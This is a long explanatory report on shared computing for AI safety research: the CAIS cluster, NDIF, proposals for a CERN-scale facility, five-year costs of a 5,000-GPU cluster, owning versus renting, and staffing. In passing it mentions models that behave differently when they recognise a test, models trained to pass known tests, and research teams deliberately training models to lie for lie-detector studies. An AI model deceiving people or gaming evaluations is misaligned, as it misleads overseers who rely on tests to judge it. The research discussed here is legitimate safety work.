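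The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened its 256-GPU cluster in February 2023. The cluster uses Nvidia A100 chips, introduced in 2020, and runs in Oracle's commercial cloud, according to *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud*, a customer story from WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software.

By November 2023, about 200 people had used the cluster, for 63 projects and 32 papers, according to *AISN #28* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). A year later, CAIS's *AISN #45* (2024) put the totals at around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from 2024. WEKA reports just over 200 researchers after sixfold growth in 18 months. The cluster opened in February 2023, so that growth probably ran until at least August 2024. Most likely, WEKA is counting current users and CAIS is counting everyone who has ever had access.

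Professors at more than a dozen universities, from Berkeley to KAIST in South Korea, have used the Center for AI Safety's cluster. Some of the resulting papers showed how to get past the safeguards on chatbots, another presented a simple lie detector for language models, and another was on detecting Android malware. In the Center's 2023 user survey, 70% of the laboratories that replied said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had greatly sped up their work. The respondents were receiving free computing from the organisation that surveyed them, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would have done with cash.

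The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster is no longer open to most researchers. CAIS always aimed it mainly at professors because capacity was limited, and students get an account through the professor who leads their group. The public form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, is closed to new applicants. Under a separate CAIS notice, researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, can still request access by email. Few people qualify, because Schmidt Sciences supported 27 projects in the first round of that grant programme.

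In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* still listed the cluster as an active project with free access for researchers. The same list invites people to submit questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models that came out in early 2025, so the list may be out of date. The cluster most likely still runs for existing users and perhaps a few new grant holders. With 350 users it had fewer than one GPU per person, which may be reason enough for CAIS to stop accepting more.

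In one call for proposals, reposted by the grants directory Granted AI, Schmidt Sciences let applicants ask for either money to spend on computing or access to its own computing resources. Their choices would be good evidence of which option safety researchers prefer.

The second shared facility is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which a team at Northeastern University runs with US National Science Foundation funding. Granted AI puts the funding at $9 million. Users study the internal workings of large models with published weights, including DeepSeek-R1 and several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free to researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

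On an ordinary cluster, researchers reserve GPUs, load a model onto them and run an experiment. NDIF keeps the models loaded, and all its users share them. In the system described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, specifying which of the numbers inside the network to record or change while it processes a text. The software sends these instructions as a small file to NDIF, which applies them as the model runs and returns the results. Some experiments take a fraction of a second.

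Sharing one copy of a model among many groups saves a great deal of memory. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, and at two bytes each they fill 810 gigabytes, or at least eleven GPUs of the kind in the CAIS cluster. Fifty groups with their own copies would need at least 550 GPUs just to hold the weights. With one shared copy they need at least eleven, although they will have to wait for each other if they all use it heavily at once. Sharing suits short experiments on finished models, but a group that wants to train its own model for weeks still needs its own GPUs.

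Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also looked for evidence that researchers needed such a service. They examined 184 papers on the internals of language models and compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better ones were available to download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest this is partly because large models are costly and difficult to run.

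The European pilot of the same system casts some doubt on that. *eDIF* (2025) reports that the pilot's users mostly worked with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights, and only occasionally used a model with 70 billion. About half estimated that the service saved 10% to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30% to 50%, and all wanted to keep their access. The service was convenient, but easier access to bigger models didn't by itself get people to study them. This may be partly habit, and partly because methods are easier to develop on small models.

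### Proposals for something much larger

Some people want an institution on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider. In *The Need for New “AI Telescopes”*, Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, proposed building the world's largest computing centre so that academics could train the most powerful AI systems and study their safety. He argues that AI is a subject for basic science as well as a technology, and that society shouldn't leave it to companies alone. Permanent staff would run the centre with thousands of university laboratories, organised into large collaborations like those in physics.

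In a longer version of the essay, Baldi estimates the cost at more than $100 billion over time, and perhaps $1 trillion over one or two decades. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion over its lifetime. Baldi rejects computing centres shared by a few elite universities, with budgets of $10 million to $100 million, as at least a hundred times too small.

These sums already look low for the purpose. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, $100 billion would cover about two and a half years of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure. Philanthropists couldn't pay for such a centre either, since even the most optimistic forecast of new giving is $40 billion a year across all causes.

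Baldi acknowledges that governments would have to agree on the project and move quickly while AI is advancing fast, and that the project would compete directly with industry. Governments can also withdraw support after construction starts. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion on it. Its estimated cost had passed $10 billion, and prominent physicists from other fields had testified that the collider would take money from more useful research.

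A more basic objection for AI safety is that a centre that trains the world's most powerful systems adds another competitor to a race that many safety researchers want to slow down, and its systems could themselves be dangerous. Supporters can reply that a public institution would be more open to outside scrutiny than a company and could stop when it found a problem. That depends on who controls it, because governments worried about foreign rivals might want the centre to move faster and keep its results secret.

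A second group wants big science for AI safety to grow from the bottom up. One Alignment Forum post proposes that small groups of basic scientists, engineers and policy specialists work on narrow problems, such as testing one assumption in the argument that a system is safe. As they develop common methods, the groups would join into larger collaborations that eventually need a shared institution. The main argument for this approach is that AI safety has no agreed theory or goal. A government or company that sets one now may commit thousands of people to the wrong approach, whereas many small groups are more likely to include somebody who notices an unexpected danger.

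The drawback is speed. The post itself says academics are unlikely to mobilise across disciplines at present, and if they did, they might not choose the problems that matter most for safety. CERN is only partly a precedent for doing without a central decision, because physicists argued for it but a dozen European governments created and paid for it in 1954. The physicists also broadly agreed on the kind of machine they needed, while safety researchers have no comparable agreement.

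At the scale of 5,000 GPUs, the bottom-up route looks better. The machine is far too small to train models that compete with the companies' best, so a central plan to do that would fail. It is, however, large enough to support dozens of groups. A compromise between the two proposals, based on the genome project, is to run a pilot first and concentrate the money only after the method works.

### Matching safety tasks to the two forms

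Some safety tasks already resemble sequencing, and others probably never will.

| Task | What it has in common with sequencing | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| Running fixed test suites on each new open-weight model | Same steps each time, with a cost per test | Production centre |
| Repeating published experiments | A clear result, though each experiment needs some setting up | Production centre |
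| Training sets of models that misbehave in known ways | Repeatable once someone has a reliable recipe | Small teams first, then a production centre |
| Inspecting the internals of large open-weight models | Everyone needs the same loaded models but asks different questions | Shared service such as NDIF |
| Looking for new kinds of failure | Very little | Many small teams |
| Inventing ways to train models or detect lies | Very little | Many small teams |

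Running test suites is the closest match to genome sequencing, and the same arithmetic applies to both. Sequencing machines read fragments from random places in the genome, so they miss some bases by chance. If they read each base *c* times on average, the share they miss is about e^(−c), which is 5% when *c* is 3 and 0.03% when *c* is 8. That is why the genome project's centres read each piece of DNA eight or more times. Similarly, if a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of test runs, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is about e^(−np). For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs leave a 5% chance of missing it, and 8,000 runs leave a 0.03% chance.

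Small groups rarely run the same test thousands of times, because it is expensive and dull, but a production centre could. If it tested a model in 1,000 situations, 3,000 times each, and each run took a tenth of a GPU-hour, one model would need 300,000 GPU-hours. Testing twenty models a year would take 6 million GPU-hours, or 17% of what the 5,000-GPU machine supplies.

The comparison fails in one important way, because the genome didn't change while people were sequencing it, whereas developers can train a model to pass a known test, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. An evaluation centre therefore needs a steady supply of new tests from people outside it. It should probably keep some of them secret, contrary to the Bermuda policy, but it could still publish the scores quickly.

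Replication would need less computing. At 80% utilisation, the CAIS cluster would have supplied about 3.4 million GPU-hours between its opening and the end of 2024. The true figure is probably lower because storage problems left some GPUs idle. Repeating all the work behind its 109 papers, including failed experiments, would therefore take at most 10% of one year on the larger machine. Getting other people's code to run is the harder part, though research agents now reduce the work involved.

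Funders can get the variety needed to find new kinds of failure by supporting many groups at once. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, chose 60 teams for the first round of its Alignment Project, which gives researchers money and computing from a £27 million fund. If the whole fund went to those teams, each would get £450,000 on average. A production centre that hired the same people couldn't do this work, because nobody could tell them in advance what to produce.

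A facility can also combine open access with a single mission. In biology, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Accelerating and Scaling Biological Sciences With AI* invited outside groups to compete for time on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, but only to build models too large for ordinary university equipment. On the 5,000-GPU machine, testing twenty models and repeating the CAIS papers would use a little over a quarter of the GPU time available in a year. Production work of this kind would justify a small permanent team inside a user facility, but it wouldn't use all of the machine's time. Small teams could develop a new test there and pass it to the permanent staff once two groups that ran it separately got the same result.

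## Costing the equipment over its whole life, and owning against renting

Whether the 5,000 GPUs serve outside groups or a permanent team, someone has to pay for them until the day they go out of service. A full budget covers the running costs and the cost of closing the facility as well as the purchase. Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, write the total for a computer that a university owns as:

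Total cost = AC + MC + TS + TPC + TCC

AC is the price of the equipment, MC is the cost of maintenance, TS is the pay of the people who run the system, TPC is the cost of electricity, and TCC is the cost of the space. TPC is the product of the power the computers draw, the hours they run, the price per kilowatt-hour, and a factor for cooling and other losses in the building.

### Running costs and working lives

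NASA spent about $8.8 billion developing the James Webb Space Telescope and budgeted $861 million for its first five years of operations, or about $172 million a year. Brookhaven National Laboratory's X-ray source, an accelerator that opened in 2015, cost $912 million to build, and around 2020 the US Department of Energy was spending roughly $110 million a year to run it. The National Science Foundation is paying for a new national supercomputing centre in Texas. Its budget request for 2026, *Leadership-Class Computing Facility*, puts construction at $457 million and operations at about $40 million a year.

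| Facility | Cost to build | Cost to run per year | Running cost as a share of building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Webb Space Telescope | $8.8 billion | $172 million | 2% |
| Brookhaven X-ray source | $912 million | $110 million | 12% |
| Leadership-Class Computing Facility | $457 million | $40 million | 9% |

The telescope's share is low partly because nobody can visit it to repair or upgrade it. The accelerator and the supercomputer have similar shares, but accelerators last much longer. Brookhaven's previous X-ray source ran from 1982 to 2014, and CERN intends to run the Large Hadron Collider, which started in 2008, until about 2041. The Hubble Space Telescope has been working since 1990. A supercomputer typically lasts five to seven years.

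If the new Brookhaven source runs for 30 years at the same yearly cost, the government will spend $3.3 billion running it, more than three times what it cost to build. Ten years of running the Texas facility would cost $400 million, slightly less than building it. If equipment lasts only five years and costs 10% of its purchase price to run each year, its total running costs would be half the purchase price. The owner of a GPU cluster therefore has to worry at least as much about paying for its replacement as about paying for operations, which are the main worry for accelerator managers.

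### The collider that Congress cancelled

The Superconducting Super Collider was planned as a 54-mile ring under Texas that would collide protons at about twenty times the energy of any accelerator then running. The Department of Energy estimated its cost at $5.3 billion in 1987 and $8.25 billion in 1991. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in June 1993 that the 1991 estimate left out $1.2 billion the department expected others to pay, and put the full cost above $11 billion (*Federal Research*, 1993).

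Some of the increase came from design changes, and some came from the way Congress funded the project. GAO estimated that yearly limits on funding would add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion and delay completion. If a project gets less money in a year than its schedule requires, construction slows down, but managers still have to pay most of the staff and overheads for every extra year. The department tried to hold the total down by cutting or postponing parts of the project, and considered delaying one of the detectors. The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that the auditors thought this only moved costs into the future.

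In April 1992, when Congress had provided about $1.3 billion for the Superconducting Super Collider, GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) predicted that the more the government spent, the more likely it was to keep paying, even if costs rose. Congress cancelled the collider eighteen months later. By then the government and the state of Texas had spent over $2 billion, and the contractor still had more than 80% of the project to complete. *Looking Back* (1993), the American Institute of Physics' first appraisal, listed rising cost first among the reasons. Foreign governments had also pledged only a fraction of the $1.7 billion the Department of Energy was counting on, and many members of Congress wanted to cut the deficit. Congress then had to set aside $640 million to close the project.

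A GPU cluster is much less exposed to this kind of failure because it can be useful before it is complete. A funder who runs short after buying a fifth of the 5,000-GPU machine can stop there and still have a working cluster of 1,000 GPUs, whereas a fifth of a collider produces no physics. Installation also takes months, so there is less time for costs to grow. But the prediction that money already spent protects a project was wrong for the collider, and a cluster's users shouldn't rely on it either.

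### Replacing a national supercomputer

The Leadership-Class facility is a better guide to costs. Its main computer, Horizon, will have 4,000 GPUs and replaces Frontera, which entered service in 2019. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) at the University of Texas at Austin runs both. Horizon will do about ten times as many high-precision calculations per second as Frontera, according to *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (Stanzione, 2026), by TACC's director. It will draw about 13 megawatts, roughly double Frontera's 6.

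NSF asked for proposals in 2017 and started designing the second phase in July 2019. Outside experts reviewed the design in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and NSF made the construction award in July 2024. The schedule allows 34 months for construction, with acceptance in the 2027 fiscal year and a year in reserve. Getting from the call for proposals to a finished facility takes about ten years, which is longer than the working life of the chips.

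The planners dealt with this by choosing the computer late. The early design did not depend on a particular site, and TACC was still preparing to buy Horizon in early 2025. TACC also opened an interim machine, Vista, in 2024 so that users could start moving their software to new types of chip. Horizon's GPUs are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, announced in March 2024. If NSF had specified the GPUs in 2019, they would have been several generations older.

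TACC rents the hall for Horizon from Sabey, a data centre company that fitted it out for TACC. Renting space for your own computers in someone else's data centre is called colocation. TACC (2024) expects to use the site for later systems too. When NSF's support ends, the hall goes back to Sabey and the university keeps the computers for other uses, so NSF estimates the cost of closure at zero.

Funding for operations is less certain. NSF plans to provide it for five years, with a possible five more, but only if funds are available. Officials in Texas had worried that the Trump administration's cuts to NSF would stop the project, according to Axios' *University of Texas beefs up supercomputing* (2025), but by November 2025 they said it was going ahead.

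### What 5,000 GPUs cost over five years

Nvidia's server prices are rarely public, but the grey market allows an estimate. In November 2026 dealers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with Blackwell B300 chips, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). That implies an American price of $570,000 to $680,000. Each server holds eight GPUs, so the machine needs 625 servers.

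Horizon is a useful guide to power use. Each of its GPU racks holds 144 GPUs and draws about 215 kilowatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU including the other parts of the rack. At that rate, the 5,000-GPU machine would draw about 7.5 megawatts, or about 9.4 megawatts with an extra quarter for cooling and losses.

| Item | Five-year cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 625 servers | $390M | $625,000 each, the middle of the November 2026 range |
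| Network and storage | $60M | Assumed 15% of the price of the servers |
| Space in a rented hall | $90M | Assumed $200 per kilowatt per month for 7.5 megawatts |
| Electricity | $37M | 9.4 megawatts at an assumed 9 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Repairs, support contracts and software | $68M | Assumed 3% of the equipment's price each year |
| Staff | $30M | Assumed 25 people at $240,000 a year each |
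| **Total** | **$675M** | |

The equipment costs $450 million and running it costs $45 million a year, or 10% of the equipment cost, close to the 9% for the Texas facility. The total is between about $625 million and $720 million across the range of server prices. Errors in the assumed items would change the total less. Doubling the cost of electricity, for example, would raise it by about 5%.

*Adding It Up*, from the investor newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports a similar figure from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build. At that rate, 7.5 megawatts would cost $375 million and 9.4 megawatts $470 million. Huang's figure is for enormous sites with the newest equipment, so a small buyer would probably pay more per megawatt.

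Nvidia has told its biggest customers that servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of memory prices, according to *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would add about $59 million to the cost of the servers.

Running all 5,000 GPUs every hour for five years would supply 219 million GPU-hours, so the machine costs $3.08 per available GPU-hour. What matters to the funder is the cost per hour that someone uses:

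| Utilisation | GPU-hours used in five years | Cost per used GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 88 million | $7.71 |
| 60% | 131 million | $5.14 |
| 80% | 175 million | $3.85 |

Almost none of the cost falls when the machine is idle. Electricity does, but it is only about 5% of the total.

### What renting costs

In July 2026 a GPU of the same generation, the GB300, rented for about $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 an hour at a price fixed for six years. These figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*). Both rates are well above the earlier figure of $2 to $3, which suits chips a generation or two older. At $4.00 an hour, the machine's yearly output would be worth $140 million.

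A customer with a long contract pays for every hour, used or not. Reserving 5,000 GPUs for five years at $4.00 per GPU-hour would cost $876 million, about $200 million more than owning them, whatever the utilisation. The rent includes space, power and repairs, but the funder would still need staff to help users.

The comparison changes if the funder can rent only the hours that researchers use. Owning is then cheaper when utilisation is above a break-even level:

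Break-even utilisation = $675 million ÷ (219 million × average rent per GPU-hour)

At $4.00 the answer is 77%. But the rent for a given chip falls as newer chips come out, so today's price for a one-year contract is a poor guide to the average over five years. Nishball and colleagues expect one-year rents over six years to average slightly more than $4.00. Rents that start at $6.75 and fall 20% a year would average $4.15 over those six years, which is consistent with their forecast.

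| One-year rent, starting at $6.75 | Average over five years | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | $6.75 | 46% |
| Falls 20% a year | $4.54 | 68% |
| Falls 42% a year | $3.00 | Over 100%, so renting is always cheaper |

The middle case is the most plausible. In that case, owning a cluster would save about $120 million over five years at 80% utilisation, but renting would be cheaper at 60%. Few cloud companies sell capacity that flexibly, though. In mid-2026 most wanted five-year commitments, and the few still offering one-year terms sometimes asked for full payment in advance.

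The owner pays $450 million at the start, while a renter can invest that money until the bills arrive. If the funder's investments earn 5% a year, the $4.00 break-even rises from 77% to about 85%. The renter loses this advantage if the cloud company demands full payment in advance.

People who run research computers report larger savings from owning. Snapp-Childs and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that outsourcing a university's computing would have cost three times as much, and an estimate that the US government would have paid two to three times more for the services of the XSEDE supercomputing programme. Stanzione says replacing TACC with commercial cloud computing would cost $400 million to $500 million a year. TACC spent a little over $100 million on research last year, though it expects to spend over $200 million this year. The people reporting these savings all run or study such centres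 for a living, and TACC's machines are busy almost all the time.

For the 5,000-GPU machine, the ratio of renting to owning depends mostly on which rental price is used. Renting costs 2.2 times as much as owning at the one-year price, held constant for five years, and 1.3 times as much at the six-year price. Large buyers pay even less. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that companies pay $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt per year on five-year contracts, compared with about $40 million on contracts of three to six months. At Horizon's 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, that is roughly $1.70 to $3.20 an hour on the five-year contracts and $6.80 on the short ones. The cheapest five-year contracts cost much less than the $3.08 the funder would pay to own, though the customers were companies like Microsoft.

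Nvidia has started promising to rent GPUs from smaller cloud companies at set prices if they can't find other customers. In an example that Nishball and colleagues place at the low end, the guaranteed price averages $2.36 per GPU-hour over six years. They expect a typical operator renting at guaranteed prices to break even or lose a little money. The 5,000-GPU machine would cost about $2.74 per available GPU-hour over the same period. A nonprofit is unlikely to run a cluster more cheaply than a specialist company, so owning saves it money only when cloud companies charge a large profit margin.

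Sharing the machine probably matters more than owning it. A shared cluster rented at $4.00 per GPU-hour and used 80% of the time costs $5.00 per used hour, while an owned one used 40% of the time costs $7.71. If each safety group rented its own GPUs at the same price and used them half the time, it would pay $8.00 per used hour. Snapp-Childs and colleagues accept that the cloud is better for some purposes, such as bursts of demand, and for institutions too small to hire staff.

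### Buying chips as a hedge, and as a brake

A critic of *Just Compute* asked why researchers should prefer machine time to cash. One reason is that an owned machine can be cheaper per hour. On the figures above, it supplies an hour for $3.85 at 80% utilisation, while a group that takes cash and signs a one-year contract pays $6.75, so the same money buys the group 43% fewer hours. At 40% utilisation, the owned machine costs more than the contract and the critic is right. Some groups would also prefer cash because they could spend it on salaries.

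Another reply in the discussion was that owning GPUs is a hedge against rising prices. If AI systems soon start to automate valuable research, an hour of GPU time could become worth far more. Ordinary credits, which are a fixed amount of money, would then buy fewer hours, while an owner would still have the same number. The commenter wasn't sure there was a cleverer way to make that bet.

For most of 2026, buying chips as a hedge against rising rents would have paid off. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that GPU rents rose during the year, and in April SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to trying to buy drugs. But on 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. A funder who had bought chips that autumn because rents were rising would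 have bought near a peak.

The possible saving from owning is larger than the possible loss, at least in the cases above. For a machine at 80% utilisation, owning saves about $510 million if rents stay at $6.75 for five years, and costs about $150 million extra if they fall by 42% a year. But a six-year rental contract at a fixed price also protects against rising rents, and it spares the funder from running the machine. Owning would also hedge only part of what safety groups buy. Phillips reports that the price of tokens, which the groups buy to use companies' models, fell while GPU rents rose.

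*Just Compute* drops the idea of running a data centre, which was meant to ensure that computing would be available and to take chips away from AI companies. Colocation, as at TACC, meets the first aim because the funder owns the chips, while someone else looks after the building, cooling and power supply.

The second reason is the proposal's claim that buying chips for academics would slow down the most advanced AI, because its developers are short of computing. The equipment for the 5,000-GPU machine costs less than Anthropic spends on computing in five days, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nishball and colleagues forecast that the world will spend well over $2 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2028. If *Just Compute* raised $1 billion a year, that would be at most 0.05% of the total. If the computing available to AI companies doubles every year, taking away 0.05% would delay them by log₂(1/0.9995)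 years, or about six hours. At $10 billion a year, the delay would be two to three days.

Even these estimates are too high, because manufacturers would respond to extra orders partly by making more chips, and some of the buyers who missed out would be hospitals, universities and small companies. The author recognised the second problem and had hoped to avoid displacing other cloud users. Spending $10 billion to delay AI by two days would be very poor value, so the case for buying chips has to depend on the research.

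### Credits and small machines

Many funders give out cloud credits instead of owning equipment. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which the British government announced in July 2025, offered grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services credits. At $4.00 to $6.75 an hour, £5 million buys roughly 1 million to 1.6 million GPU-hours, about 3% to 5% of what the 5,000-GPU machine would supply in a year.

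Credits need no staff or building, and the recipient can start within days. They may also be cheap for the donor, because giving away spare capacity costs a cloud company less than its list price. But a researcher can't spend them on salaries or with a cheaper supplier, and how much compute they buy depends on the price. A million dollars of credit buys 250,000 GPU-hours at $4.00 an hour and about 148,000 at $6.75.

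The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, is paying for local hardware instead. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* asked for proposals, due by 31 October 2026, for small computing clusters that people could easily set up and run themselves. Foresight argues that renting exposes researchers' data, that prices are rising, and that cloud companies or governments could divert the computing to other uses. It notes that five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing.

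The grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000. A full B300 server costs at least $570,000, so even a $100,000 grant would pay for only one of its GPUs and that GPU's share of the rest of the server. Recipients would have to buy cheaper or older chips, which can still run and fine-tune small open-weight models. The best reason to own such a machine is security. A team that trains models to behave dangerously, or stores the results of tests on dangerous abilities, may not want those models or results on a shared commercial system.

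Utilisation is the weak point, because one person's machine will be idle most nights. The call suggests selling the spare capacity to outsiders, which would lower the cost but weaken the security that justified the purchase. The proposals also need a plan for repairs, because Foresight usually pays a grant as a single lump sum, which will probably be gone by the time a fan or a GPU fails in the third year.

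### How the plans fail

The most familiar failure is running out of operating money. In the mid-1990s the US Department of Energy was running several accelerators and reactors well below capacity because it couldn't pay for more hours, and Congress added about $100 million to the 1996 budget to run them closer to capacity. A cut would do more harm to a GPU cluster. Of its $45 million yearly running cost, only the $7 million for electricity falls much when the machine runs fewer hours, because rent, support contracts and salaries stay the same. A funder who gave only two-thirds of the running money would therefore lose far more than a third of the work.

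A funder with $500 million should therefore spend only part of it on equipment. At the proportions above, the full budget pays for about 3,700 GPUs and five years of running them. The funder should also commit the running money at the start, perhaps in a separate account, since a new director or a fall in the donor's share price could otherwise leave no money to operate the machine.

A project can also have money for the building but not for the computer. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £800 million for a national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which had already spent £31 million on a building to house it. The government restored the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million, after a delay of almost a year.

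Buying too early is also a mistake. The 5,000 GPUs cost $450 million and last five years, so they lose $7.5 million in value each month, even if the hall has no power yet. A six-month delay would waste $45 million, as much as a year's running costs. Buying before the users are ready is just as wasteful, because a machine that runs at 40% utilisation in its first year does only half the work it should have done while its chips are most valuable.

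Splitting the purchase reduces that risk. The funder could buy 2,500 GPUs now and the other 2,500 two years later, when it could choose a newer generation and would have a better idea of demand. It would have fewer GPU-hours until the second purchase, which matters a lot to donors who think advanced AI is close. Prices could also rise in the meantime, as they will in early 2027.

The last decision is when to stop running the machine. According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), lenders to CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, assume that its chips lose their value evenly over six years and are then worth nothing. But a machine can be worth running after its purchase price has been written off. The 5,000-GPU machine costs $45 million a year to run and supplies 35 million GPU-hours a year, or $1.28 per GPU-hour. It is worth keeping as long as renting the same computing would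 cost more than that. If rents fall 20% a year from $6.75 per GPU-hour, it is worth running for eight years. If they fall 42% a year, renting becomes cheaper in the fifth year.

A shared computing facility with a fixed budget can end up paying to run old chips when its users could rent better ones in the cloud for less. Telescopes don't have this problem, because nobody rents out a better one for less each year. The funder of a computing facility can avoid it by checking the rental price once a year and deciding at the start whether the same donors will pay for a successor.

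## Staffing the facility

The $675 million budget for the 5,000-GPU machine allows for 25 staff, who account for less than 5% of the total. Older facilities spend a far larger share on staff. Whether a GPU cluster can run with fewer people depends on what the staff at the older facilities do.

### What the staff do for a visiting team

*Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (Deems, 2026) lists the jobs behind a supercomputer, from technicians, electricians and the plumbers who look after liquid cooling to librarians. Deems used to run allocations for ACCESS, the US programme that replaced XSEDE. In a rented hall, the landlord employs most of the building trades, but the funder has to find everyone else.

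Suppose three researchers win 200,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 256 GPUs for about a month. They want to train open-weight models to lie and then see which lie detectors catch them. Before the award, a review administrator collected their proposal, found reviewers, and asked an engineer whether the machine could run the experiment. Accounts staff now create the team's logins and record the hours it uses. Security staff decide where the team may store its deceptive models and who else can open the files.

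Software staff keep the usual programming tools working on the machine's chips. Data staff copy popular open-weight models to shared storage once, so that teams don't each download their own. When a team's jobs crash, user support staff answer its questions, and system administrators check for a faulty GPU or cable.

The team may also work with a facility scientist, who is employed to help outside users and often does research at the facility too. This person might notice that the team saves its progress only every 12 hours, so a crash at a random moment would destroy six hours of work on average. On 256 GPUs, that is 1,536 GPU-hours, or about $5,900 at $3.85 per hour. Saving every hour would cut the average loss to 128 GPU-hours. When the project ends, data staff help the team publish whatever it can safely release, and accounts staff reclaim any unused time.

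In 2024 a typical ACCESS project took nine days from request to first use of a machine. Approval took less than a day, but about five days passed between a project gaining access to a machine and running anything on it. That last step took seven days in 2022, so there is some room to shorten it.

### How many people facilities employ

Three institutions in or near Switzerland publish enough about 2025 to compare their spending on staff. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) includes the cost of running the Large Hadron Collider, excluding the experiments. *Facts and figures* covers the whole Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), which runs Switzerland's main X-ray and neutron sources. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) publishes its accounts in *Finance & Resources Extract 2025* and its headcount in *An Engine for Innovation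 and Cutting-Edge Research in Switzerland* (2026).

| Facility | Staff | Staff cost | Other running costs | Staff share of running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider, machine only | 294 | CHF 58.4M | CHF 67.1M | 47% |
| PSI, whole institute | about 2,300 | CHF 295.0M | CHF 113.6M | 72% |
| CSCS | 140 | CHF 21.8M | CHF 22.0M | 50% |

The budget for the 5,000-GPU machine allots $6 million a year to staff, or 13% of the $45 million annual running cost. The share is low partly because the running cost includes $18 million in rent for the machine's hall, but even without the rent, staff would account for only 22%.

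PSI's share is the highest partly because the institute employs many scientists to do its own research. CSCS spends nearly a quarter of its running costs on energy, which leaves a smaller share for salaries. The collider's share depends on the year, because CERN spent only three-quarters of the machine's materials budget in 2025. On the budgeted figures, staff would have accounted for 39%.

Comparing staff with users is harder. CERN as a whole had the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff and 12,639 users, or 20 staff per 100 users. Adding its 1,235 fellows and graduates raises that to 30. But CERN's users do a lot of the work themselves, because they build and run the detectors. The two largest experiments had over 2,400 doctoral students between them, while CERN supported only 258 in total.

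A team visiting an X-ray source may stay for two days and need staff on hand, whereas a supercomputer user can log in from home for months. Astronomers who win time on a space telescope never operate it themselves. Operations staff schedule the observations, and software does the first round of processing. A low ratio of staff to users can therefore mean that the equipment is easy to use, or that the users' own universities are paying for support.

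For a GPU cluster, staff per GPU is a better guide. CSCS has about 1.3 staff per 100 GPUs on its main machine, Alps, which has more than 10,000. That ratio suggests about 65 people for a 5,000-GPU cluster. This may be too many, because CSCS also does other work, such as supporting Switzerland's weather forecasts, and only 65% of its staff spending goes to the programme for outside researchers. Counting only 65% of the staff gives about 42 people, which is probably too few, because some of the GPUs also serve CSCS's other customers.

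### Whether facility scientists improve the research

Facility scientists give some visiting teams much more help than others. D'Ippolito and Rüling, in *Research collaboration in Large Scale Research Infrastructures*, interviewed people at a neutron source and found arrangements that ranged from a full service, for visitors who knew little about the instrument, to collaboration between equals. Avadykian, Bousedra and Wolff, in *User Community Dynamics at a Large-Scale Research Infrastructure*, compared two groups of users at SOLEIL, a French X-ray source. The newer community relied on go-betweens, while the established one treated the facility's scientists as peers.

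In the largest study of the results, *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 273,109 papers from the publication lists of 76 facilities. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that papers rarely cite together. They identified facility staff by their employer and trained a model to predict which authors had led the work and which had supported it.

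After adjustments for field, year, team size and the lead scientists' records, 37.2% of papers with a staff co-author were novel, compared with 35.8% of papers without one. The figure was 37.9% when staff shared the lead and 35.9% when they only supported the work, which is about the same as for papers without a staff co-author.

Visiting leaders who had never written a paper with the facility's staff gained much more. For them, having a staff co-author went with an 18% to 22% higher chance of a novel paper, and it hardly mattered whether the staff member led or supported. For leaders who had worked with the staff member before, a staff co-author in a supporting role brought no gain, and one who shared the lead brought about 4%. The gain was also larger in health research (16%) than in the physical sciences (4%), perhaps because health researchers know less about X-ray beams than physicists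 do.

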